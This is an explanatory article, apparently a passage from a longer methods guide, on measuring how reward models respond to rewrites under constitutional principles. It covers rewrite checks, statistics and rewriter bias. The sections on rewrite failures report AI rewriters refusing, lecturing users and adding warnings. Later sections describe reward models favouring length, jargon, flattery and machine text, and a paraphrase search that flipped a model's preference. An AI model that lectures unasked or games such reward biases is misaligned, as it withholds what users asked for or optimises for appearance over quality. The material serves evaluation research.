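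A stricter remedy is to decide whether a text needs revising before asking for a critique. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making a chatbot follow a written constitution without retraining it. The chatbot first rates its own response from 1 to 5 on each principle, and it writes a critique and a revision only if a rating falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at 3. This saves computing time and avoids damaging responses that were already fine. However, the self-ratings tended to flag violations that a separate, stronger model did not flag, so a tester would do better to leave the decision to the stronger model.

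The average effect of revision depends on whether it includes texts that were skipped because they already follow the principle. Suppose 80 of 200 source texts are skipped for this reason, and revising the other 120 raises their scores by 1.0 on average. The average over all 200 is then 0.6. The 1.0 figure measures how much the reward model's scores change when a text is revised, while the 0.6 figure also depends on how many source texts broke the principle.

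### Ways a rewrite can go wrong

A rewriter can replace the response with a refusal. Chacón Menke and Tan instruct the model in their revision prompt to refuse politely if the question is harmful. A refusal may be the right edit under a principle against assisting crime, but under "The AI should tell the truth" it removes the claims that the rewriter was supposed to correct. Marx's source texts are replies to provocative queries, so refusals could be common. If the rewriter refuses under all twenty principles, the twenty rewrites and their scores will be nearly identical. Bai and colleagues found that their revisions were rarely evasive, but they used a model with no harmlessness training.

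An aligned rewriter may also fail to follow the principle. Bell and colleagues tried a constitution that asked for harmfulness instead of harmlessness. The responses became more combative, but the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests, and it refused to answer 12% of the queries. A tester who tries to make responses worse may therefore change only their tone.

Lecturing is another common problem. In one of Zhang's examples, a user asks which bank robbers were best at getting away with it, and the model begins a numbered list with John Dillinger. In its critique, the model finds nothing offensive in the response but remarks that the question hints at admiration for criminals. The revision opens with a passage on the severity of crime instead of the list. The instruction to address problematic assumptions in the user's question encouraged this.

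Bai and colleagues had a related problem later in training, when their chatbot became too harsh with some users. They reworded some of the principles for comparing answers to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and this seemed to help. A tester could likewise add "do not lecture the user" to the rewriting prompt, but would need to add it for every principle so that the instruction doesn't create a difference between them.

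In Chacón Menke and Tan's study, Llama-3.1 often identified an answer as harmful, then added a warning without removing the harmful content. If a reward model scores such a rewrite higher than the original, the difference may only reflect the added warning.

The model can also write a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse, as Bai and colleagues sometimes found. They solved this by showing the model worked examples of both in a consistent format. Marx's instruction to reply with only the revised response serves the same purpose. When that instruction fails, the reward model scores a critique as if it were an answer to the user. *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, recommends worked examples, a good system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) or cleaning up the responses afterwards, especially for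 small models.

Even a model that follows its instructions perfectly will produce a strange text if the principle has nothing to do with the query. One of Bell and colleagues' deliberately difficult principles was to bring major events in US history into every response. In one conversation with a parent who wanted to motivate a child to do chores, Mistral-7B, a small open model, revised its advice to mention the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad as examples of responsibility and teamwork. The revision follows the principle, but if a reward model gives it a lower score, the cause could be either the references to history or the departure from the subject.

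Revisions can also lose useful content. Claude Haiku 3.5 revised an answer about taking lecture notes because the answer didn't mention local resources. The new version recommends campus workshops and tutoring centres throughout, but it drops much of the original advice on how to take notes. It also drops the answer's only historical reference, even though the same constitution included a principle about history. A score change for this rewrite would reflect both the added local information and the lost content.

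### Checking a rewrite

Three checks catch most of these failures: whether the rewrite follows the principle better than the original did, how much the text has changed, and whether it still answers the query.

A separate language model can do the first check by rating the source text and the rewrite on the principle, without being told which is which. Bell and colleagues used GPT-4.1 this way to rate responses from smaller models from 1 ("completely violates") to 5 ("completely conforms"). They also asked 50 people to rate a sample. The model's judgments of whether a response violated a principle matched people's 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for the other. People agreed with each other 85% and 80% of the time, so the model was about as reliable as another person.

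On queries from hh-rlhf, which Marx also used, one round of critique and revision cut the share of principle violations from 10.4% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.8% to 7.7% for Mistral-7B. The models had seen the principles before writing their first responses, so Marx's source texts leave much more to fix. The difference between the two models also means that the choice of rewriter affects how closely the revised text follows the principle.

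Bell and colleagues suspect that their judge favours responses that mention the principles by name. A rewrite that begins "To be completely honest" might get a higher rating for honesty without being any more truthful. A second judge from another developer gives some protection against one model's quirks. Kim and colleagues had two such judges rate the same 800 critiques and revisions, in groups of four. The judges agreed on a best one in 89.5% of the groups, and when both rated one of a pair above the other, they favoured the same one 77.9% of the time. Two judges can still share a weakness, so a tester should also read some of the rewrites.

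Kim and colleagues have a judge rate how fully a revision carries out its critique. The fish revision would rate well because it addresses all four faults, including the two that have little to do with Bruce's principle. A tester should instead have the judge rate the text against the principle and some of the other principles. If a rewrite for truthfulness raises the truthfulness rating from 2 to 4 but the politeness rating from 1 to 5, its effect on the reward model's score could easily come from politeness.

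The simplest measure for the second check is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" takes one substitution. In the fish example, only "of" and two instances of "and" can stay in place. The revision replaces the other five words of the original and adds 43 more, so the distance is 48. The smaller edit suggested above has a distance of 7.

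Edit distance treats a harmless rewording as a large change. Embedding similarity is less affected by wording. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two texts, their similarity is usually

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u as a vector. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Embedding similarity can miss small changes that matter, however. The two sentences about Australia are likely to get very similar embeddings although one is false.

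No single cutoff works for either measure, because correcting a date should barely change a text, while turning shoplifting tips into a harmless answer means replacing nearly all of it. The measures are more useful for choosing which rewrites to read and for comparing principles. For example, if rewrites for honesty change the text twice as much as rewrites for asking clarifying questions, the larger score changes for honesty may only reflect the larger edits.

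For the third check, a judge can read the query and the rewrite, without the original, and decide whether the rewrite responds to the query. This would catch the bank-robber lecture and any critique the model returned by mistake. Refusals need a separate label, because whether they are acceptable depends on the principle.

These checks can't remove a change that nearly every rewrite shares, such as tidier spelling, which is why Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice. Discarding failed rewrites can also skew the sample. If the rewriter mostly fails on the most harmful source texts, the remaining sample will be milder than the original, and the samples will differ between principles. A tester should report how many rewrites failed under each principle, and compare principles only on the source texts for which every rewrite passed.

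## Turning score changes into a measure of sensitivity

Twenty principles and 200 source texts produce 4,000 score changes for each reward model, and a tester has to condense them into one number per principle. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different results for which principle matters most.

Let xᵢ be the query in text i, yᵢ the original response, and yᵢₖ the response after rewriting under principle k. The effect of principle k on text i is

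dᵢₖ = r(xᵢ, yᵢₖ) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ).

### Summarising the effects

Suppose a tester rewrites five texts under two principles and gets these effects:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Principle B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, Marx computes six summaries of such effects. Four of them have standard definitions:

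| Summary | Principle A | Principle B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| Median | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank sum | 15 | 15 |

The reward model is more sensitive to A when measured by the mean, but to B when measured by the median. Text 5 causes this disagreement, because without it A's mean drops to 0.90 while B's stays at about 1.08.

Whether text 5 deserves that much weight depends on why its effect is so large. If the rewriter mainly repaired a broken source text, the median is safer. But if text 5 was the only one that contained a serious lie, a test of honesty should pick it up, and the median can miss such cases. For example, if a principle applies to only 80 of 200 texts and the rewriter leaves the others unchanged, the median effect will usually be zero, no matter how strongly the reward model responds to those 80.

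The standard deviation measures how much the effects vary between texts. It is a poor measure of sensitivity by itself, because a principle that raised every score by exactly 3 would have a standard deviation of zero.

To calculate the Wilcoxon sum, the tester ranks the effects by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For A, the effect of 0.5 gets rank 1, the two effects of 0.8 share ranks 2 and 3 and so get 2.5 each, 1.5 gets rank 4, and 3.5 gets rank 5. The total is 15. For B, 1.0 gets rank 1 and the four effects of 1.1 get 3.5 each, which also makes 15. The ranks of any five positive effects add up to 15, whatever their size. With 200 texts the maximum is 20,100, and if nearly every rewrite raises the score, the sums for all the principles will be close to that maximum. Statisticians use this test to decide whether effects centre on zero, not how large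 they are.

Some software instead reports the smaller of the positive and negative rank sums, and Marx's post does not specify which version it uses. In the example, the smaller sum is 0 for both principles. In general, the smaller sum is highest for the principle with the most mixed effects, so the reward model would appear most sensitive to that principle.

Marx's other two summaries are the mean and median of "percentile effects", a term the post does not define. It may mean a change in rank. If a source text scores higher than 30% of all source texts and its rewrite scores higher than 75% of them, the effect is 45 percentile points. Using ranks removes the units, but it compares scores across different queries, which is unreliable for Bradley-Terry models. If the term means percentage change, the problem is worse, because reward scores have no meaningful zero. For example, a rise from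 −0.1 to 0.9 would count as a change of −1,000%.

For Bradley-Terry models, a tester could also convert each effect into σ(dᵢₖ), the predicted probability that a judge prefers the rewrite, and average the probabilities. This gives 76% for A and 75% for B, which are nearly equal. Text 5 has less influence on this average because an effect of 1.1 already gives 75%, and an effect of 3.5 gives only 97%. The preference flip rate, which measures how often a change to the text reverses the reward model's choice between two responses, also limits the influence of extreme effects.

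Marx found that the principles generally ranked similarly under different summaries, so conflicts like the one between A and B may be uncommon. But the summaries could agree without any of them measuring the right thing. Marx suggests that people would have to judge the summaries by talking to language models trained with different reward models.

### Shares and standard deviations

After computing a summary Sₖ for each principle, Marx divides it by the total:

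shareₖ = Sₖ / (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₂₀).

The shares for one reward model add up to 100%, so with twenty principles the average share is 5%. In the two-principle example, A's share is 57% by the mean, 42% by the median, and 50% by the signed-rank sum.

Shares make it possible to compare reward models that score on different scales, but they discard the overall size of the effects. Consider three reward models with the same shares:

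| Reward model | Mean effect of A | Mean effect of B | A's share | Standard deviation of scores | A's effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 57% | 2.84 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 0.108 | 57% | 0.284 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.108 | 57% | 2.84 | 0.05 |

Models 1 and 2 differ only in the scale of their scores. Model 3's scores barely change in response to either principle, relative to how much they vary for other reasons. A developer who cares about these principles would want to avoid Model 3, but couldn't detect this problem from the shares.

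A principle's share also depends on which other principles are in the list. If five principles have equal effects, each gets 20%. Adding "AI should not lie" to a list that already has "The AI should tell the truth" could cut each share to about 17% and raise honesty's combined share to 33%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Shares of the total can't be read as proportions when effects have opposite signs. Suppose three principles have mean effects of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5. They add up to 1.0, so the shares are 200%, −150% and 50%. If the total is negative, each share has the opposite sign from its effect, so a principle that lowers the score appears to raise it. If the total is zero, the shares are undefined. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids these problems and gives 50%, −37.5% and 12.5% in this example. Marx's rewrites generally raised scores, so the problem may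 not have come up there, but it would if a tester included principles that lower the score.

The alternative is to divide each mean effect by the spread of the reward model's scores, as in the last column of the table. Reber and colleagues do this with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. This method keeps the sign of each effect and distinguishes model 3 from the others, and adding a principle to the list doesn't change the results for the rest.

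The tester still has to choose which spread to divide by. Dividing by the standard deviation of the effects themselves would measure consistency more than size. It would give about 1.2 for A and 24 for B, because B's effects are so uniform. The spread of scores over all source texts is a better choice, but it includes the arbitrary constants of the different queries. Using the typical gap between two responses to the same query avoids this problem. The hh-rlhf dataset has two responses for every query, so the tester can score both and take the standard deviation of the differences. An effect of 0.5 would then mean that the rewrite moved the score by half the typical gap between two responses to the same query.

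### One factor at a time

Marx describes the test as a form of global sensitivity analysis and calls the score changes "elementary effects". Both terms come from the study of computer simulations, such as climate or flood models, where analysts want to know which inputs affect the output most. The most popular method is one-factor-at-a-time (OAT) analysis, which *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) defines as varying one input while keeping the others fixed. In a flood model, an analyst might increase the rainfall, record the change in water level, reset the rainfall, then do the same with soil moisture.

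Ordinary OAT analysis starts from a single baseline. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris proposed in 1991 to repeat it from many random starting points. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give the elementary effect of input j as

EEⱼ(X) = [y(X₁, …, Xⱼ + Δ, …, Xₘ) − y(X)] / Δ,

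where X is the starting point, y is the output, m is the number of inputs and Δ is the size of the step. From each starting point, the analyst moves every input once, in random order, without putting the earlier ones back. With r starting points this takes r(m + 1) runs of the simulation. Marx's test needs the same number of scores if each source text counts as a starting point: 200 × 21 = 4,200 per reward model.

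Morris summarised each input by the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. A large standard deviation means that the input's effect depends on the starting point, either because the output responds unevenly to that input or because the input interacts with others. The standard deviation is better used this way than as a measure of sensitivity. In the five-text example, A's standard deviation of 1.22 is a reason to read the texts and find out why their scores change by such different amounts.

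An important input can have a mean effect near zero if its positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a principle asks the AI to be funny, and the rewrites raise the score by 1.5 on light-hearted queries and lower it by 1.5 on equally many serious ones. The mean effect is zero, although the reward model responds strongly to humour. Campolongo and colleagues propose averaging the absolute values instead. They call this measure μ*, and it would be 1.5 here. They recommend computing the ordinary mean as well, because μ* does not show the direction of the effect.

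A rewriter's random choices of wording can inflate μ*. This is less of a problem in the simulations that Morris had in mind, because the same input always gives the same output. In a rewriting test, if wording choices alone move scores up and down by half a point, the mean effect will still be close to zero, but μ* will be about half a point for every principle.

A rewrite also has no step size Δ. An analyst can raise every numeric input by the same fraction of its range, but rewrites for different principles differ in size. The change in a judge's rating can substitute for Δ. If a rewrite raises a response's honesty rating from 2 to 4 and its reward model score by 1.5, the effect is 0.75 per rating point.

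*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof that OAT analysis is inefficient. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the proof with a cube. Each point in the cube is a combination of three inputs, with the baseline at the centre. Moving one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it reaches lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills 0.25% of the space, and with twenty, the number of principles in Marx's test, about one part in 40 million.

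This objection applies only partly to Marx's test. Saltelli and colleagues count Morris's method as global because it measures effects at many points, and Marx's test also starts from many points, its 200 source texts. However, these texts are all rejected responses, and no rewrite deliberately combines two principles. The test can't show, for example, whether the reward model still rewards honesty in a response that is already kind.

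A tester can check whether two principles interact by rewriting the same texts under both at once. Suppose honesty alone adds 1.0 to the score, kindness alone adds 0.5, and a rewrite for both adds 0.8. Without an interaction, the combined effect would be 1.5, so the interaction is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7. Twenty principles form 190 pairs, and testing them all on 200 texts would take 38,000 extra rewrites, so it makes more sense to test a few pairs that are likely to conflict, such as honesty and kindness.

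### Principles that overlap

OAT analysis also assumes that the analyst can keep the other inputs fixed, but a rewrite for honesty may make a response kinder too.

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, measures the same kind of overlap in training. It uses eleven versions of a small language model, each trained for a different trait, such as humour, sarcasm or goodness. Language models judged every version on all eleven traits, which gave an 11-by-11 table of results. The diagonal shows whether training for a trait strengthened it, and the other cells show side effects. On average, training raised the intended trait by 156 points on an Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. But the version trained for sarcasm gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the version trained for misalignment. Training for lovingness lowered the score for goodness.

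When the researchers put the traits in the prompt instead of training them in, the link between sarcasm and misalignment was no longer apparent. The overlap between two traits therefore depends partly on how a developer produces them, so a tester needs to measure it for the rewriter in use.

A similar table would work for rewriting. The judge model that checks the rewrites rates every source text and every rewrite on every principle, and the tester records the average change. With three principles, the result might look like this:

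| Rewritten for | Change in honesty rating | Change in kindness rating | Change in clarification rating | Mean effect on reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Kindness | 0 | +2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Asking for clarification | 0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | 0.5 |

The diagonal entries are all 2.0, so the rewriter followed each principle about equally well. A low diagonal entry would mean that the rewrites had failed and that the tester should ignore the effect in that row. The other entries show spillover between principles. Rewrites for honesty also made the responses much kinder, but rewrites for kindness did not make them more honest.

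Per rating point, the reward model is most sensitive to kindness, although the honesty rewrites had the largest raw effect. In the table, the kindness rewrites changed only kindness, raising it by two points and the score by 1.2, or 0.6 per point. The honesty rewrites also raised kindness by 1.5 points, which would account for 0.9 of their 1.3 effect on the score. That leaves 0.4 for two points of honesty, or 0.2 per point, a third of the effect of kindness. The same calculation gives 0.1 per point for asking for clarification.

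With real data, the tester would use regression to find the values per point that best fit all the rewrites together. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied regression to hh-rlhf without rewriting the texts. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and the study regressed a reward model's scores on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt. With the other features held equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, and eloquence added 0.81 points. The reward model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2.

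Regression can't separate the effects of principles that always rise and fall together. Revel and colleagues checked for this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. They dropped features with a factor above 5, meaning the others predicted more than 80% of the variation. If two principles overlap this much, a tester should merge them or write a more specific rewriting instruction. The tester can also add columns for length and formatting, since the regression would otherwise attribute their effects to whichever principle tends to accompany them.

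Some spillover is legitimate. Rewrites for "The AI should have good qualities" ought to raise the ratings for honesty and kindness, because both are good qualities. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) tested automated judges by damaging texts in one specific respect at a time and identifying which ratings should drop for each kind of damage. A tester could take a similar precaution by marking the cells that should change before looking at the ratings. Psychologists make the same distinction when they validate questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses their terms, convergent validity for agreement between related measures and discriminant validity for the lack of it between unrelated ones.

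The judge can also create spillover that isn't in the texts. People who like one thing about an essay tend to rate its other qualities too highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve language models that graded essays on several traits. After an adjustment for real links between the traits, a judge's ratings of different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. When models and two people graded the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. Asking for each rating in a separate request should reduce the problem, but rating 4,200 texts on 20 principles would take 84,000 requests. Rating all versions of 30 randomly sampled source texts would take 12,600.

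Agreement between judges doesn't rule out such errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple models that read only the surface form of texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The paper argues that a valid judge must be sensitive to the quality in question and invariant to other edits. A tester can check for both with a few dozen hand-made edits, such as some that change a correct date to a wrong one and others that change only the date's format.

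### Confidence intervals and false alarms

A different set of 200 source texts would give slightly different sensitivities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, which allows an estimate of how far the sample's average might be from the larger set's average. If s is the standard deviation of n effects, the standard error of their mean is s/√n. For a large sample, a 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For five texts, the multiplier is 2.78.

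In the five-text example, this gives an interval of −0.09 to 2.93 for A and 1.02 to 1.14 for B. The tester can be much more confident that B raises the score, even though A has the higher mean.

To compare two principles, the tester should subtract their effects text by text and calculate an interval for the mean difference. Here A minus B is 0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.5 and 2.4. The mean is 0.34 and the interval runs from −1.15 to 1.83, so five texts are too few to tell which principle has the larger average effect. With 200 texts and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.51, and the tester could conclude that A has the larger average effect.

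Pairing makes the comparison more precise when the two principles tend to have large effects on the same texts. If the effects have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the comparison, as doubling the number of texts would. The source text's score also cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the scores of the two rewrites.

The rewriter's random choices also add noise. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging them, and a tester can do the same with rewrites. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third. Doubling the number of questions would require the same number of answers and cut the variance by half, so it is better to add source texts if they are available. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's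 output is, because this can bias the results.

These formulas assume that the texts are independent. The twenty rewrites of one source text are not, which matters when a tester combines principles, as Marx does when comparing the two groups of voters. Miller found that ignoring such clusters made standard errors up to three times too small on real benchmarks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. For a rewriting test, the tester would draw 200 source texts at random with replacement, keep all twenty effects of each, recalculate the shares, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The same paper also uses a null test, a comparison in which no real difference exists. A tester could do this by rewriting the texts twice under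 the same principle and checking that the two sets of effects are about equal.

Testing many principles produces false alarms even when every confidence interval is calculated correctly. If none of twenty principles had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair of these principles takes 190 tests.

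Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends starting with a single overall test. Applied to principles instead of language models, it splits each effect into four parts:

dᵢₖ = μ + αₖ + δᵢ + γᵢₖ.

Here μ is the average effect of all the rewrites, including the shared rewrite effect, αₖ is the part specific to principle k, δᵢ is the part specific to text i, and γᵢₖ is noise. The null hypothesis of the overall test is that every αₖ is zero. This test is more informative than testing whether each principle's mean effect is above zero, because almost any rewrite of a bad response raises its score.

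If the overall test finds a difference, the tester can compare pairs with a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, giving about 0.026% for 190 pairs. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result, divides 5% by one fewer test for each result after that, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it, with either method.

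A tester who only wants a shortlist of principles can accept a few false alarms and use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits their expected proportion among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both this method and Holm's, and corrects for every comparison, including those the user might not report. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* applies the same kind of limit to elementary effects and their interactions.

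None of these corrections helps if the tester tries all six summaries and reports the one with the most striking ranking. The tester should choose the summary before seeing the scores.

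## Why an aligned rewriter distorts the measurement

Marx's rewriter, GPT-4o-mini, is an aligned model, meaning its developer trained it to write responses that people like. Reward models learn to predict what people like, so they tend to score the rewriter's prose highly whatever principle it is following. Marx acknowledges this in *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* and gives tidy formatting as an example. The rewrites generally scored higher than the originals, but some of that increase probably came from polish rather than from the principles.

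Reward models favour such prose strongly enough to work as detectors of machine-written text. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) compared a reward model's scores for creative writing by people and by GPT-4. Given a random text of each kind, the reward model scored GPT-4's higher about 93% of the time. On the same measure, two purpose-built detectors reached 81% and 96%. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to alignment training, which optimises language models for human preferences. The gap could be smaller for Marx's source texts, which came from a chatbot rather than people, but crowdworkers had rejected those texts, which could widen it.

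### Two readings of one score rise

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also reports that revisions raised a reward model's scores, and presents this as evidence that the revisions were less harmful. That conclusion assumes that the reward model can detect harm. Marx's test instead assumes that the rewrites follow the principle better than the originals, and uses the scores to evaluate the reward model.

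Someone who trusts a thermometer can likewise use it to find out whether water is boiling, and someone who already knows the water is boiling can use it to check the thermometer. But a single reading of 100°C can't establish both that the water is boiling and that the thermometer is accurate.

A tester therefore needs evidence about the rewrites from another source, such as the judge model that checks whether they follow the principle. Even if they do, the reward model could still be responding to off-target changes.

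### How a shared effect hides differences

The mean effect of principle k has two parts:

mean effectₖ = c + tₖ.

Here c is the shared rewrite effect, the score change that any rewrite by this rewriter would cause, and tₖ is the part specific to the principle. The table gives the shares of four principles for three values of c:

| Principle | t | Share if c = 0 | Share if c = 0.5 | Share if c = 2 |
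|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 8% | 19% | 23% |
| B | 0.2 | 17% | 22% | 24% |
| C | 0.3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| D | 0.6 | 50% | 34% | 28% |

The reward model responds six times as strongly to D as to A. With no shared effect, the shares reflect this. When c is 2, the mean effects are 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.6, and the difference almost vanishes. In general, the gap between the shares of principles j and k is

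(tⱼ − tₖ) / (Kc + T),

where K is the number of principles and T is the sum of all the t values. As c grows, every share approaches 1/K, which is 5% for Marx's twenty principles. Marx cut off part of the vertical axis in the chart of mean effects to make the differences between principles easier to see. A large shared effect would explain why this was necessary, but so would twenty principles that really do matter about equally.

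The shared effect can also create false differences between reward models. Suppose two reward models both have the t values in the table but reward polish differently, with c at 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. They respond identically to D, but D's share is 34% for the first and 28% for the second, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the first gives D more weight.

The tester can't work out c from the mean effects alone. A mean effect of 2.1 could be a c of 2 plus a t of 0.1, or a c of 1 plus a t of 1.1. But if every principle's rewrites get the same boost, c cancels when the tester subtracts one principle's mean effect from another's. D's lead over A is then 0.5 whatever the value of c, so c doesn't change the order of the principles.

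A reward model that scores long responses higher will further raise the score of whichever principle's rewrites add the most words, and this can change how the principles rank.

### Features that move the score

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how reward models respond to features that a rewriter might change by accident. They had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of a response at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They used double rewriting to correct for GPT-4o's other changes. Four reward models then chose between the plain and exaggerated versions, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. Two of the reward models had the same base models as the ones Marx tested.

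The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People preferred the lists about as much as the models did, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake. But if a rewrite for honesty also turns a paragraph into a list, the score may rise because of the list rather than the honesty.

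Extra length can also lower a score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on maths questions, each with a wrong answer and a correct one. The correct answer had a normal version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. An older reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did so less often. The same rewrites could therefore have a positive c in one reward model and a negative c in another. For the four principles in the table, a c of −0.3 would make the mean effects sum to zero, so the shares would be undefined.

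Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty, which would affect the results for some principles more than others. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Rewriting text to be more truthful may well add phrases like this. If the measured effect of honesty is small, the tester can't tell whether the reward model fails to reward accuracy or rewards accuracy but penalizes hedging.

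Even a paraphrase can change a reward model's score. In one reWordBench test, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, an aligned model, paraphrase the query and both responses. This lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat questions and by 11.8 points on safety questions, which are closer to Marx's source texts. These figures probably understate the problem for a rewriting test, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and a change can shift both scores without reversing their order. Some changes in reWordBench had little effect on accuracy but still moved the scores drastically, although part of that movement may come from changes to the query.

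In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers searched for paraphrases that would reverse a reward model's choice. They tested four reward models, partly on response pairs from the test set that Marx used. For each pair, they found the words that most influenced the scores, had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the choice flipped. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One response suggests deep breathing instead, and the other expresses pleasure that the user enjoys alcohol. The reward model preferred the first response originally, but preferred the second after both were lightly reworded.

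This experiment shows that wording can outweigh a difference in content that people care about. It doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip a choice, because the researchers kept searching until they succeeded. They also reversed choices by adding a warning to the better response and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. Rewriters often add warnings and reassurances too.

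### Whether reward models favour their relatives

Reward models may also favour text from language models related to them. *RewardBench 2* tested this by having eight language models answer 977 prompts and ranking the answers by reward model score. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern held whichever preference data the reward models were trained on.

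Fein and colleagues looked at writing style more directly. For each of ten language models, they calculated how typical a response was of that model compared with the others, then correlated this with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model's scores had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some language models. The calculation requires the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word, so they couldn't include OpenAI's models. We therefore don't know how strongly GPT-4o-mini's style correlates with any reward model's scores.

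Christian and colleagues provide a possible explanation for these preferences. The differences they found between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also appeared in the word probabilities of the two base models. A reward model may therefore inherit a preference for text that its base model would have been likely to write.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) suggests that this family preference is small compared with language-model judges' general taste for machine-written text. It reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. After accounting for each writer's general popularity and each judge's general liking for machine text, judges chose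 their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Żatuchin owns a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses public data.

Other studies have found that some judges favour models from their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges did this, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards related models. None of these judges was a reward model, but if reward models behave similarly, most of c would remain after replacing GPT-4o-mini with an aligned model from another company.

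### Starting from rejected responses

Marx used rejected responses partly to reduce this distortion, but the choice may have increased the shared effect. If a response breaks off mid-sentence, all twenty rewrites will probably complete it, and the resulting gain becomes part of c.

A tester could instead have the rewriter answer each query and use those answers as the source texts. The source text and the rewrite would then have similar polish, so c should be small. But an aligned model's answers usually follow popular principles already, so the rewriter may have little to change. The tester could also use both kinds of source text and check whether the principles rank in the same order.

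### Control rewrites

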